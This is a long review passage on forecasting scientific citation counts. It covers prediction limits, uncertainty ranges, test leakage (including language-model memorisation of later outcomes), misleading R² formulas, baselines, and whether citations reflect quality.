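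Researchers in another field often revive a neglected paper. Among the top 1,000 papers, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a split in a small social group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, then became popular after Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method for finding communities in networks. Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index revived around 2000, when researchers working on web search and the misuse of journal impact factors took an interest in his later articles.

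Little of this was predictable from the original papers. Even a forecaster who had read Zachary's study closely in 1977 and knew everything about its author and journal would have had to foresee a new branch of network science to predict its later citations.

### Four classes of physics papers

Papers other than sleeping beauties can also mislead a forecaster. Reia and Fontanari tracked 50 years of citations to 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968. Each paper had at least ten citations in its first five years, so the study leaves out true sleeping beauties. Only about a fifth of the papers in the same journals met that threshold.

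Each paper's curve shows the share of its 50-year citations that it had received by each year. A clustering program grouped papers with similar curves into four classes. It assigned each paper to the class with the nearest average curve, recalculated the averages, and repeated both steps until the classes stopped changing. The last column of the table gives the approximate 50-year total for a paper with ten citations after two years, calculated by dividing ten by each class's average share at that point.

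| Class | Papers | Citations received in first two years | 50-year total implied by ten early citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1,686 | More than 50% | Under 20 |
| Fairly fast | 1,654 | 24% | 42 |
| Fairly slow | 955 | 14% | 71 |
| Slowest | 374 | 7% | 143 |

After two years, the classes had nearly the same distribution of citation counts, so a paper's class was almost impossible to tell from its count. After ten years, the slower classes had higher medians, and after 50 years they were clearly ahead. A paper from the slowest class had about a 60% chance of being in the top tenth, so that class, with only 8% of the papers, made up nearly half of the top tenth.

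The entry rule probably strengthens this link between slowness and success. A paper that gets only a fifth of its 50-year citations in the first five years needs a total of at least 50 to enter the study, while a paper that gets nearly all of them in those years can enter with a total barely above ten. Among all physics papers, slowness would be a much less reliable sign of eventual success.

Reia and Fontanari then gave several models the first ten years of data and forecast the count at year 50. A naive baseline that assumed no further citations did best for the fastest class, and the WSB model did best for the other three. In the slowest class, though, the WSB model's average error was about 40%. If a forecast is 40% too low, the true count is about 1.7 times the prediction. Yearly citations to papers in this class typically rose until about year 20, and ten years of data don't show when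 that rise will end.

Reia and Fontanari also tried ARIMA, a general method for extending a series of numbers from its recent values and changes. It reproduced the citation histories almost perfectly but gave the worst forecasts for the two fastest classes.

A forecaster who knew each paper's class could use the naive baseline for the fastest papers and expect much more growth from the slowest. But the program derived the classes from the full 50 years of citations, so nobody can know a paper's class at year two or even year ten, though the count at year ten gives some indication.

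### Guessing the type before the count

Chakraborty and colleagues tried to predict at publication which type of trajectory a paper would follow. They used features of the paper, its authors and its venue, such as how many papers the authors had already published and the range of fields in the reference list. A support vector machine first assigns a new paper to one of their six types. A regression trained only on papers of that type then forecasts the new paper's citations in each of the next five years.

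For papers from 1996 to 2000, the method had an R² of 0.87 in the first year and 0.74 in the fifth. A single regression trained on all types of paper together, with the same features, had R² values of 0.55 and 0.48. Much of the gain came from separating papers with an early peak from those with several peaks. When Chakraborty and colleagues merged these two types, the fifth-year R² fell to 0.50.

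The reported accuracy of 0.78 for the first stage is the average of six separate success rates, which range from 0.61 for steadily falling papers to 0.96 for little-cited ones. The figures in the results table work out to 92% of papers classified correctly, but labelling every paper "little cited" would have been right for 77%. Both percentages are somewhat uncertain because the table contains 205,733 papers, while the stated size of the test set is 146,620.

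If the first stage misclassifies a paper, the second stage bases its forecast on the wrong group of papers. For example, the first stage classified 20% of the papers with an early peak as little-cited, so their forecasts were based on papers that average less than one citation a year. To measure the effect of such mistakes, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the test with every paper's true type. R² rose by only 0.02 in year one but by 0.15 in year five, from 0.74 to 0.89. The mean squared error in year five fell from 4.18 to 1.90.

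No forecaster could reach the 0.89, because the true type depends on at least ten years of citations, including the ones to be predicted. Even the 0.74 is probably optimistic, because the training papers went up to 1995 and nobody could have labelled the newest of them until about 2005, long after the test papers appeared.

Because of the five-year limit, the test also hardly shows whether the method can predict the height of a late peak, which is the hardest part of the problem. Late peaks come at least five years after publication.

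### Missing information and chance

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacked information that existed at the time, or because the outcome depended on later chance events. Better data and models can reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, describe the limit in terms of R². Imagine grouping papers that are identical in everything one could know at the forecast date. Their citation counts will still differ, and no forecast can account for these differences. The highest possible R² is

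1 − (average variance within groups) / (total variance)

If the total variance is 100 and the variance within groups is 60, even a perfect model has an R² of 0.40.

Nobody can observe the variance within these groups, because no two papers are identical and each has only one history. Martin and colleagues studied the question on Twitter, using data on 852 million posts to predict how often users would share a post. Predictions based on a post's content had an R² below 0.05, while those based on basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, reached nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised the R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. Other features then made little difference.

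Martin and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variation is due to chance. This is plausible, but their features may all have missed the same thing, such as whether a post was funny. In *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) leave open whether such prediction failures come from too little data or from inherent unpredictability.

### The music-market experiment

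A direct way to measure chance is to run the same history several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with 48 songs by unknown bands. Their 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used each song's share of this group's downloads as a measure of its quality, meaning how much these listeners liked it without seeing what others had chosen. They randomly assigned the other participants to eight separate "worlds", which also showed how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

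In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. On average, a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so the difference was more than ordinary variation between groups of listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of in a random grid.

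Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most between worlds, which makes the size of a big success especially hard to predict. *Leading the Herd Astray* tested a more extreme case by showing 12,207 participants inverted download counts, so that the least popular songs looked the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole didn't settle into the inverted order.

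Citations resemble downloads in that authors can see the counts, search engines may rank papers by them, and authors copy references from one another. But an author usually needs a paper on a particular subject and has to justify the choice to reviewers, which should make citations more predictable than downloads of unknown songs. However, Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is far stronger in real markets than in their experiment. It could also be stronger in science, where fame can build up over decades.

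Some papers are listed near the top of an announcement by chance, which allows a more direct test. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied the daily email that announces new astrophysics preprints in order of submission. Many authors submit just after the deadline to appear at the top, so Haque and Ginsparg looked separately at papers submitted later that reached the first three places by accident. Several years later, these papers had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found a similar effect in a weekly email that listed economics papers in an effectively random order. Papers at the top were about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited.

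A single day's luck can therefore raise a paper's citations by about a third. This is a large effect for such a trivial cause, but it is small compared with the differences between papers. In natural logarithms, the rise from 9 to 12 citations is 0.29, about a quarter of the standard deviation that Radicchi and colleagues found within fields. Chance could still explain much of the variation if many such accidents happen to a paper and early ones affect later ones, but each of these studies measured only one accident.

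A paper published in two journals is the nearest equivalent to observing the same paper in parallel worlds. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, found 4,532 pairs of papers with the same title, first author and number of references in two journals with different impact factors. The copies in the higher-impact journals averaged 11.9 citations and the others 6.33. A forecaster doesn't have to treat this difference as chance, because the journal is known at publication. But the copy in the higher-impact journal was cited more in only 44% of pairs, while the other copy was cited more in 22% and the remaining 34% were ties. The text and the impact factor together therefore leave a good deal of the outcome unexplained. Some of that could still be due to missing information rather than chance, such as which of the two journals had more readers interested in the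 subject.

### When the average is an impossible outcome

Because some of the error is unavoidable, a useful forecast has to describe the possible outcomes and how likely they are. Suppose a paper has 15 citations after three years. In an invented case, there is an 80% chance that interest is nearly over and the paper will end up with 20 citations, and a 20% chance that another field will adopt its method and bring the total to 220. The expected count is

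0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 220 = 60

Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of ending up with 20 citations and a 20% chance of ending up with 220. A forecast of 60 is the best single number under squared error, even though it will be wrong by either 40 or 160. A model trained on the logarithms of citation counts would forecast about 32, which is also an impossible outcome. A model trained on absolute error would forecast 20, which gives no sign that the paper might succeed.

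Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of receiving 20 citations and a 20% chance of receiving 220, so its expected count is 60. That forecast is useful to a funder with a hundred such papers, which together would receive about 6,000 citations. It is misleading for a hiring committee with only one, because a paper almost certain to receive about 60 citations would have the same forecast. The committee could distinguish the two papers by the chance of passing 100 citations, which is 20% for the first and nearly zero for the second.

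The physics papers that Reia and Fontanari studied give a more realistic example. Citation counts at year two hardly differ between the classes, so each class's share of the papers is roughly the chance that a new paper of the same kind will belong to it. A paper with ten citations after two years then has a 36% chance of ending up below 20, a 35% chance of reaching about 42, a 20% chance of about 71 and an 8% chance of about 143. The median is 42 and the mean is about 48. These figures ignore the variation within each class, so the real range would be wider.

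A forecaster can report such a distribution in full or only a few quantiles, such as the counts that 10%, 50% and 90% of similar papers will not exceed. For a decision with a clear cutoff, the probability of passing it may be enough. Stegehuis and colleagues predicted quantiles because papers with the same early count and impact factor can have very different totals 30 years later.

The highest quantiles are difficult to estimate directly. In a group of 500 similar papers, only five lie above the 99% quantile. Stegehuis and colleagues found that the most cited papers in each group follow a power law, which allows a forecaster to extend the distribution from a better-known quantile:

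q(p) = q(0.95) × (0.05 / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Here q(p) is the quantile and α measures how quickly the tail thins out. If 5% of similar papers pass 100 citations and α is 2, the formula predicts that 1% will pass about 224.

### Calibration, coverage and width

A forecast of "20% chance" can only be tested over many papers. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that among 1,000 papers given a 20% chance of passing 100 citations, about 200 do. Similarly, about half of all papers should fall below their forecast median and about 90% below their forecast 90% quantile. Forecast ranges have the right coverage if they contain the outcome as often as stated.

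Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecast that gives every paper a 10% chance of reaching the top 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between papers. Martin and colleagues describe a similar gap in an earlier Twitter study, where R² was about 0.98 for average predictions against average outcomes but only about 0.34 for individual posts.

Coverage has the same weakness, because a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome. The WSB model's figure of 93.5% therefore means little on its own. Among forecasts with the right coverage, those with the narrowest ranges are the most useful.

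The interval score is one way to judge a range's width and accuracy together. For a 90% range, it adds the width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 10 to 100 citations and another gives 0 to 2,000. If the paper gets 60, they score 90 and 2,000. If it gets 160, the narrow range scores 90 + 20 × 60 = 1,290, which is still better than 2,000. Applying the score to the logarithms of citation counts keeps a few huge counts from dominating the average.

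A forecaster whose model predicts only single numbers can add ranges with conformal prediction. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) describes the basic method. The forecaster fits the model to one set of papers, applies it to a separate set with known outcomes, and records the errors. If 90% of the errors are smaller than 1.2 on a natural-log scale, the forecaster adds a margin of 1.2 on either side of each new forecast. This is a factor of about 3.3, so a forecast of 30 citations becomes a range of about 9 to 100.

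It is important to base a forecast's range on the errors of past forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which forecasts the performance of AI models, warns that ranges are too narrow if they only reflect how much the predictions vary when the model is refitted on random samples of the data. With enough data, the fitted curve hardly changes from one sample to the next, but individual outcomes still scatter around it.

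A single margin is too wide for predictable papers and too narrow for unpredictable ones. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) points out that the method guarantees coverage only overall, so coverage may be much lower for some groups. For example, a 90% range could cover 95% of 900 medical papers but only 45% of 100 mathematics papers, and still cover 900 of the 1,000 overall. A forecaster can reduce this problem by setting separate margins for groups that are visible at the forecast date, such as fields or levels of early citations. This won't work for papers that will later become famous, because nobody can identify them yet.

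All of this assumes that new papers behave like the ones used to set the margin. Stegehuis and colleagues found that rising citation counts alone made their forecasts too low for later papers. Citation speed can change too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the average time leading computer-vision papers took to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. Part of this fall may be an artefact, since slower recent papers may not have reached 100 citations yet and would be missing from the average. But if much of it is real, margins for a five-year forecast come from papers that gained citations more slowly than today's. Forecasters can't yet check the five-year ranges for recent papers, but they can check the one-year ranges and widen the longer-term ranges if too many papers fell outside the one-year ones.

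## Testing a forecast: leakage, faulty measures and missing baselines

Researchers usually test a forecasting method on old papers, because testing it on new ones would mean waiting years for citations. They hide the later citations from the model, make the forecasts and compare them with what happened. Mistakes are easy to make in such a test, and most of them make a method look better than it would be in use. An examiner should start by checking the data for information from the future, because a test in which the model had such information is invalid whatever measure of accuracy is used.

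### Citation counts from the future

Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that did not exist at the forecast date. It is hardest to notice in the citation counts of the training papers. In the tests of *LLM4Impact* and *PreScience*, some of these counts include citations made after the forecast date. For example, a model that makes one-year forecasts for papers from June 2020 should not be trained on the one-year count of a paper from March 2020, because nobody could know that count until March 2021. A researcher who runs the test in 2022 finds the count in the database and may use it without noticing the problem.

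In *Realistic Citation Count Prediction Task for Newly Published Papers* (2023), Hirako, Sasano and Takeda found this problem in most earlier work, including Fu and Aliferis's 2008 study and Singh and colleagues' 2015 study of citation contexts. To measure its effect, they collected 16,940 computational-linguistics preprints from 2014 to 2020. They trained BERT and SciBERT on five years of papers to predict one-year citations from titles and abstracts, tested the models on the following month's papers, and repeated this for each of twelve months.

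| Training papers | Average number | BERT | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with future counts | about 13,200 | 0.405 | 0.418 |
| A random selection, with future counts | 8,571 | 0.390 | 0.404 |
| Only those more than a year old | 8,571 | 0.366 | 0.383 |

The figures are rank correlations. SciBERT's correlation falls by 0.035 without the future counts. Having fewer training papers accounts for 0.014 of this drop. The last two rows use the same number of papers, so the other 0.021 is the effect of the leak. The future counts show which topics are about to become popular.

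One test paper used BERT, then ten months old, to work out which words in a text refer to the same thing. It ended up in the top 0.9% by citations, but the model trained only on papers more than a year old placed it in the top 14.5%. Its training papers all predated BERT, and the word "BERT" in the abstract lowered the forecast.

Leaving out the most recent year avoids leakage but discards useful data, so Hirako and colleagues looked for ways to include recent papers without using their future citations. One method estimates each recent paper's one-year citation count from its citations so far. For most papers, the estimate is the median one-year count of older papers that had the same number of citations at the same age. The most-cited tenth of papers have few older matches, so their current counts are multiplied by the average growth instead. For example, if papers typically go from 2 citations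 at six months to 6 at one year, a paper with 30 citations at six months gets an estimate of 90.

Their other repair adds an input to the model for whether a new paper cites very recent work that is already popular. Papers that cited a top-1% paper within three months of its appearance averaged 15.5 citations after a year, compared with 5.0 for papers that cited nothing so recent.

Together, the two repairs raised SciBERT's rank correlation in computational linguistics from 0.383 to 0.428, slightly above the leaky set-up's 0.418. Following the rule about the forecast date therefore need not reduce accuracy. On 7,535 biology preprints, the correlation rose from 0.303 to 0.425. The biology test ran from May 2020 to April 2021, and the words that gained most weight included "coronavirus", "sars" and "pandemic". The improvement would probably have been smaller in a year without a pandemic.

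Li and Jacobson handle recent papers differently. They train one network to forecast citations at one to five years and use each paper only for the horizons that have already passed. For a model dated 2021, papers from 2013 to 2015 contribute to all five horizons, while those from the last year before the cutoff contribute only their one-year counts. The method doesn't need to estimate the missing counts, and the network can still learn about new topics from the short-term ones.

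### Random splits and updated records

Many researchers split their papers into training and test sets at random. Some training papers are then newer than the test papers, so the model can learn what became popular after the forecast date. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared random and time-ordered tests of seven models on citations between physics papers. It measured error as the mean squared error on the logarithms of new citations.

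| Model | Random split | Time-ordered test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 1.058 | 2.659 | 151% |
| CasTemp | 1.066 | 1.924 | 80% |
| CasCN | 1.192 | 2.496 | 109% |
| VNOIP | 1.740 | 2.399 | 38% |

All seven models did worse in the time-ordered test, and the best model changed from CasFlow to CasTemp, Peng and colleagues' own model. A researcher who relied on the random split could therefore have chosen the wrong model.

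But leakage can't be the whole reason for the larger errors, because the two tests pose different problems. In the random split, every forecast starts when a paper reaches a certain age. In the time-ordered test, the models use citations from one five-year calendar period to predict those in the next, for papers of any age. This may be harder. The time-ordered test isn't free of overlap either, because the same papers can appear in both its training and test periods. Isolating the effect of leakage would require changing only the split.

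Strict time-ordered tests may underestimate how well a model will judge recent work. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) points out that these tests reserve the latest year for testing, so the tested model has learned nothing from the newest papers. The version that people use can be trained on that year too.

Even with a correct split, the features may contain information from after the forecast date. Suppose an author had four papers with 10 citations each in 2012 and then published a fifth, which now has 500. The author's average was 10 at the forecast date, but in a database downloaded today it is 108 if the older papers have gained no citations since. A model that uses today's average to "predict" the fifth paper's citations is using a number that already includes them.

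Yan and colleagues avoided this by calculating features only from earlier years. Chung and colleagues were stricter and also removed measures of prominence from a paper's publication year, because these could include events after the paper came out. They applied the same rule about using only earlier data to preparatory steps that researchers often overlook. For example, they used only the training years to decide how to compress the text embeddings, and chose the cutoffs for yes-or-no forecasts on a separate year before the test.

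It is hard to apply an exact cutoff to data that come only in whole years. If Cao and colleagues reset their citation counts to end-of-year values, the data for a January paper include eleven months of later information about its references. This hardly matters for a five-year forecast, but it could improve their forecasts for the first five months.

### Language models that have read about the papers

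A language model's training text is another source of leakage. For a model trained on web pages up to 2024, that text may include a 2020 paper, hundreds of later papers that cite it and several blog posts explaining it. This can improve the model's forecast even if it can't reproduce the citation count, because familiarity with the paper's title or method is already a sign that the paper did well.

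In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) looked for such memories in 17 language models whose training data ended in 2024. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024. The models tended to answer better about papers that were highly cited by May 2026. The rank correlation was 0.15 overall, 0.056 for papers from 2023 and 0.188 for those from 2024.

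They propose this memory as a new measure of impact, but it is a warning for anyone testing forecasts. The 2024 papers had few citations when the models were trained, so memorised citation counts can't explain the result. The models must have learned something else that correlates with later success, such as early discussion of a paper or the fame of its authors.

But the evidence is weak. With only 134 papers from 2024, the difference between the two years could easily be chance. The researchers also deliberately included papers at every level of citation, which probably raises the correlation. Their example question about titles contains the title it asks for, so a model could answer it without remembering anything.

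Memorization may have improved the results of *LLM4Impact*, since all its test papers appeared by 2020, years before its language model's training ended. Cao and colleagues argue that memorization played no part, because language models asked directly for a citation count did worse than every other method. This suggests that the models can't reproduce the counts. But the largest of them still ranked papers better than chance, so a model could have learned roughly which papers succeeded without being able to give a number. The training in *LLM4Impact* could then have taught the system to use that information.

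*PreScience* offers some evidence against leakage in a different task, in which language models describe the contribution of a future paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.90 on papers from the month before its reported knowledge cutoff and 5.06 on those from the month after, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 5.05 to 5.01. If memory had helped much, both scores should have dropped noticeably. But papers from the last month before a cutoff have had little time to be discussed online, so the comparison is weak evidence about older papers, and it doesn't involve citations.

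The cleanest solution is to test on papers that appeared after the language model's knowledge cutoff, as Li and Jacobson did when they compared their network with prompted models. Any later training must also use only data from before the test papers appeared. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a language model trained to review papers with their long-term impact in mind, reports a rank correlation of 0.651 on 218 papers that first appeared after June 2024. It also notes that this isn't a strict test of forecasting, because some of the additional training data came from 2025 and the citation counts used as labels date from December 2025.

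When only older papers are available, a researcher can try to measure how much the model has memorized about their outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this for predictions about companies. It uses the probability that a model answers "up" or "down" instead of "unknown" to measure how much the model has absorbed about a company's results in a given period. A separate number measures how strongly such memories affect the model's forecasts. One could adapt this to citations by giving a model only a paper's title and asking whether the paper reached the top 10% of its field, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. If the forecasts from abstracts are much more accurate for papers where the model gives an answer other than "unknown", memory is a likely reason.

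### Three versions of R²

Once the data are clean, the next thing to check is the measure of accuracy. R² should be one minus the total squared error divided by the total variation in outcomes:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasting the mean for every paper scores 0. A forecast worse than the mean has a negative score.

Yan and colleagues printed a different formula in their 2011 study:

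R² = Σ(predicted − mean)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

The printed formula compares the spread of the predictions with the spread of the outcomes, regardless of which papers got the high predictions. Suppose four papers have 0, 2, 4 and 14 citations, and a model predicts 14, 4, 2 and 0. The mean is 5 and both sums in the formula are 116, so this backwards forecast gets a perfect score of 1. The squared errors add up to 400, so the proper R² is 1 − 400/116, or about −2.45.

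Some researchers use the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes instead. The table compares the three versions on the same four papers.

| Predictions for papers with 0, 2, 4 and 14 citations | Printed formula | Squared correlation | Proper R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 2, 0 (backwards) | 1.00 | 0.52 | −2.45 |
| 0, 4, 8, 28 (twice too high) | 4.86 | 1.00 | −0.86 |
| 2, 3, 4, 11 (good but cautious) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

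The printed formula gives the only good forecast the lowest score. Its value can also exceed 1, although Yan and colleagues state that it always lies between 0 and 1. The squared correlation is less misleading, but it is unaffected by errors of scale and gives a forecast and its reverse the same score. It is acceptable for judging whether a model ranks papers in the right order, provided someone checks the sign of the correlation.

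The printed formula agrees with the proper one for an ordinary linear regression judged on the papers used to fit it, which may be how it got into the article. Yan and colleagues may not have used the printed formula to compute their results. One of their methods forecasts a paper's citations as the average for the five most similar papers. Even if the similarities were useless, each forecast would be the average for five random papers. Such averages have a fifth of the variance of single papers' citation counts, so the printed formula would give about 0.2. The reported values for this method go as low as 0.055, which suggests that the software used a different formula. But a few papers with extreme citation counts in the test set could also have lowered the figure, so the question can't be settled without the original predictions.

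Average error can also mislead when most outcomes are zero, as in Cao and colleagues' monthly citation counts. Forecasting zero for everything would give a small average error but identify no cited papers. Cao and colleagues therefore also report how well the monthly forecasts sort papers into classes.

### Totals that include the past

In 2012, Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording published a formula for predicting a scientist's future h-index from their current h-index, number of papers, years since their first paper, number of different journals and number of papers in leading journals. Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) reports that they developed and tested it on 3,293 scientists, including 3,085 neuroscientists. It was meant for scientists at about assistant-professor level, and Kording suggested it could help with hiring, tenure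 and funding decisions. Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013) gives an R² of 0.66 for neuroscientists.

An h-index can never fall, so a scientist's future value always includes the present one. *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013) showed how much apparent accuracy this produces. If everyone's h-index rose each year by a random amount, independent of the past, with the same mean and the same variance σ² for everybody, the variance between people would be tσ² after t years and (t + Δt)σ² after another Δt years.

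The two values have the first t years in common and nothing else, so their covariance is tσ². The correlation is therefore

tσ² / √(tσ² × (t + Δt)σ²) = √(t / (t + Δt))

and its square is

R² = t / (t + Δt)

In this imaginary world, where nobody is more promising than anybody else, a five-year forecast has an R² of 0.5 for people five years into their careers and 0.75 for people fifteen years in. The forecast looks better for older scientists only because a larger share of their eventual total already exists. This is an example of autocorrelation, the correlation of a quantity with its own earlier values.

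Mixing people with different career lengths makes the figure even higher. Suppose the h-index rises each year by one on average, with a variance of one, and careers in the sample are spread evenly from one to fifteen years. A five-year forecast then has an R² of 0.84, because people with longer careers tend to have a higher h-index both now and in five years.

Penner and colleagues also made artificial careers from real data. In one test, they pooled the yearly h-index increases of all the physicists in a dataset and built each career from increases drawn at random. A simple regression on these careers had a higher R² than the full five-part formula had on real ones. In another, they shuffled the papers among researchers but kept the number each person published each year. R² was again high, even though everyone now had the same chance of writing a successful paper. This test is less conclusive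 because some people still published more than others year after year, a real difference that a forecast may legitimately use.

Chance alone doesn't explain how well the formula predicted real careers. For prominent biologists, it had an R² of 0.63 for ten-year forecasts made in the third year of a career and 0.73 for those made in the fifth. Under the random model, the figures would be only 0.23 and 0.33. These biologists must have differed in some lasting way, perhaps in ability, field or laboratory size.

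A fairer test is to predict the increase in the h-index among people at the same career stage. The formula did much worse on this test, and worst for assistant professors of physics and other young researchers. *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013), a letter to *Physics Today*, described the same weakness among 100 assistant professors from leading American physics departments. The predictions were respectable for up to about six years when all career ages were mixed, but R² fell sharply for people in their first three years, whose careers depend most on decisions based on such forecasts.

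Even the increase in an h-index comes partly from new citations to old papers. *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (Mazloumian, 2012) separated these from citations to papers that a scientist had not yet written. Citations to existing papers were easy to predict, but citations to future papers were hardly predictable. Penner and colleagues found a low but significant correlation between the success of scientists' earlier and later papers, and suggest that their result may differ from Mazloumian's because they sampled established scientists. A hiring committee mostly wants to know about the future papers, since it would be paying for that work.

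Forecasts for single papers that start from an early citation count have the same problem. Suppose papers' five-year counts have a standard deviation of 20, and their citations over the next five years have a standard deviation of 10 and no relation to the early count. A forecaster who adds the average number of new citations to every early count gets an R² of 400/500, or 0.8, for the ten-year total, but an R² of zero for the new citations alone. The effect grows as papers age, because they often have most of their citations by the time the forecast begins.

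In the Italian data from Abramo and colleagues, the correlation of 0.98 between two-year and three-year counts is weak evidence of which papers will be cited in the third year, because the three-year count includes the first two years. Using rank correlations instead of R² doesn't help, since the totals still overlap. Someone who needs the total can reasonably judge a forecast by it, but a comparison of forecasting methods should also report the error on citations received after the forecast. Forecasts made at publication don't have this problem, because a new paper has no earlier citations.

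### Baselines, samples and the most cited papers

In Nature's report, Acuna answered the criticism by saying that the formula was better than the current h-index alone, which people were already using. The comparison is sensible, but the current h-index is a weak baseline because most people's h-index will rise. The psychologist Miguel García-Pérez tried a stronger baseline, which assumed that researchers would continue to publish and be cited at their recent rate, and found that it was just as accurate as the formula.

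A baseline also needs to produce the same kind of output as the model. *Predictive analysis of multiple future scientific impacts by embedding a heterogeneous network* predicts which authors will be in the top 0.1% by h-index. Its model has an F1 score of 0.748, and so does the trivial forecast that the authors in the top 0.1% in 2013 will stay there. The two differ on AUC, which measures how well the scores rank authors in the top group above the rest. The model's AUC is 0.969 and the baseline's is 0.852, where guessing would give 0.5. But the baseline gives only a yes or no for each author, so it ranks someone who just missed the cutoff in 2013 no higher than a beginner. Ranking everyone by their 2013 h-index would have been a fairer comparison and might have closed much of the gap.

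The choice of sample alone can make a forecast look better. Three of the groups studied by Penner and colleagues consisted of prominent scientists, including the 100 most successful authors in the journal *Cell*. Nobody in these groups had failed early and left research, so Penner and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how predictable careers are. The tests of the WSB model also left out papers with fewer than ten early citations. A forecaster can't apply that rule at publication, because it depends on citations the paper hasn't yet received.

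Mixing different kinds of journal can also improve a model's results, and in the study by Chung and colleagues this was not limited to little-cited articles. Two of the study's seven journals came from a specially cleaned collection, and 38% of their papers had more than twenty citations after two years, compared with 5% in the other five. Among the 10% of papers ranked most likely to pass twenty citations, 46% did so across all seven journals, but only 26% did within one of the five ordinary journals. The 26% is still about three times that journal's overall rate of 8%, but it is well below what an editor would expect from the pooled result.

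Finally, a good average can hide poor results for the papers that most users care about. With both repairs, Hirako and colleagues' SciBERT model had similar rank correlations in the two fields they studied. The table shows how many of the top 5% of papers it found.

| Papers selected by the model | Computational linguistics | Biology | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 34% | 52% | 5% |
| Top 25% | 76% | 90% | 25% |

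A biologist who read a quarter of the new preprints would have seen nine tenths of the papers that later did best, which is very useful. But a committee that gave awards to the model's top 5% in computational linguistics would have missed two thirds of the papers it was looking for.

### A checklist

1. Write down the forecast date, and check that every feature, training count and preparatory step uses only information from before it.
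2. Train on a five-year count only if the five years had passed by the forecast date. Use newer papers for shorter horizons, or estimate their counts.
3. Test on papers that appeared after the training papers.
4. If the method uses a language model, test on papers from after its knowledge cutoff, or measure what it remembers.
5. Print the formula for R² and make sure that a backwards forecast gets a bad score.
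6. Report the error on new citations as well as on totals, and don't mix careers or papers of very different ages.
7. Include a naive baseline, such as no further citations, continued growth at the recent rate or the average for the journal.
8. State which papers the sample leaves out, and whether a forecaster could have known to leave them out.
9. Give the share of the most cited papers that the method finds, next to the share that guessing would find.

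## Using the forecast: what citations stand for and how decisions change them

A forecast can predict citations accurately and still be a poor basis for decisions. Citations must also stand for something the user wants, such as useful or reliable research, and must still do so after people start acting on the forecasts.

### Usefulness and quality

Researchers who build on a method normally cite its source, so a paper that many people use collects many citations. Citation counts also agree to some extent with expert judgement. At ICLR 2024, for example, the papers that reviewers accepted averaged more than twice as many citations as a random selection. Acceptance itself probably caused some of this gap, since it gives a paper a place at a leading conference.

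Citations also seem to respond to the soundness of the work. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that from 2013 to 2020, reproducible computer models had on average 3.4 more citations than non-reproducible ones, or about 30% more. According to *Self-correction in science*, retracting a paper cuts its citations in the following years to less than half, although retracted papers still receive about two a year.

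The argument against using citations to measure quality is that they also depend on many other things. When two journals published the same paper, the copy in the higher-impact journal received nearly twice as many citations on average, a difference that the quality of the text can't explain.

### Findings that failed to replicate

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared the citations of 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate, which means repeating a study to see whether it gives the same result. The papers came from several fields: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153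 more citations than those that replicated. Only 12% of the later papers citing the failed studies mentioned the failure.

Experts had bet on the replication results in advance and predicted them fairly well. The papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers and editors knowingly accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

Such a trade-off could produce the pattern even if interest and reliability were unrelated in science as a whole. Suppose a journal receives equal numbers of four kinds of paper: exciting and solid, exciting and shaky, dull and solid, and dull and shaky. If it rejects only the dull and shaky papers, all the dull papers it publishes are solid, but only half of the exciting ones are. The finding may therefore hold only in leading journals.

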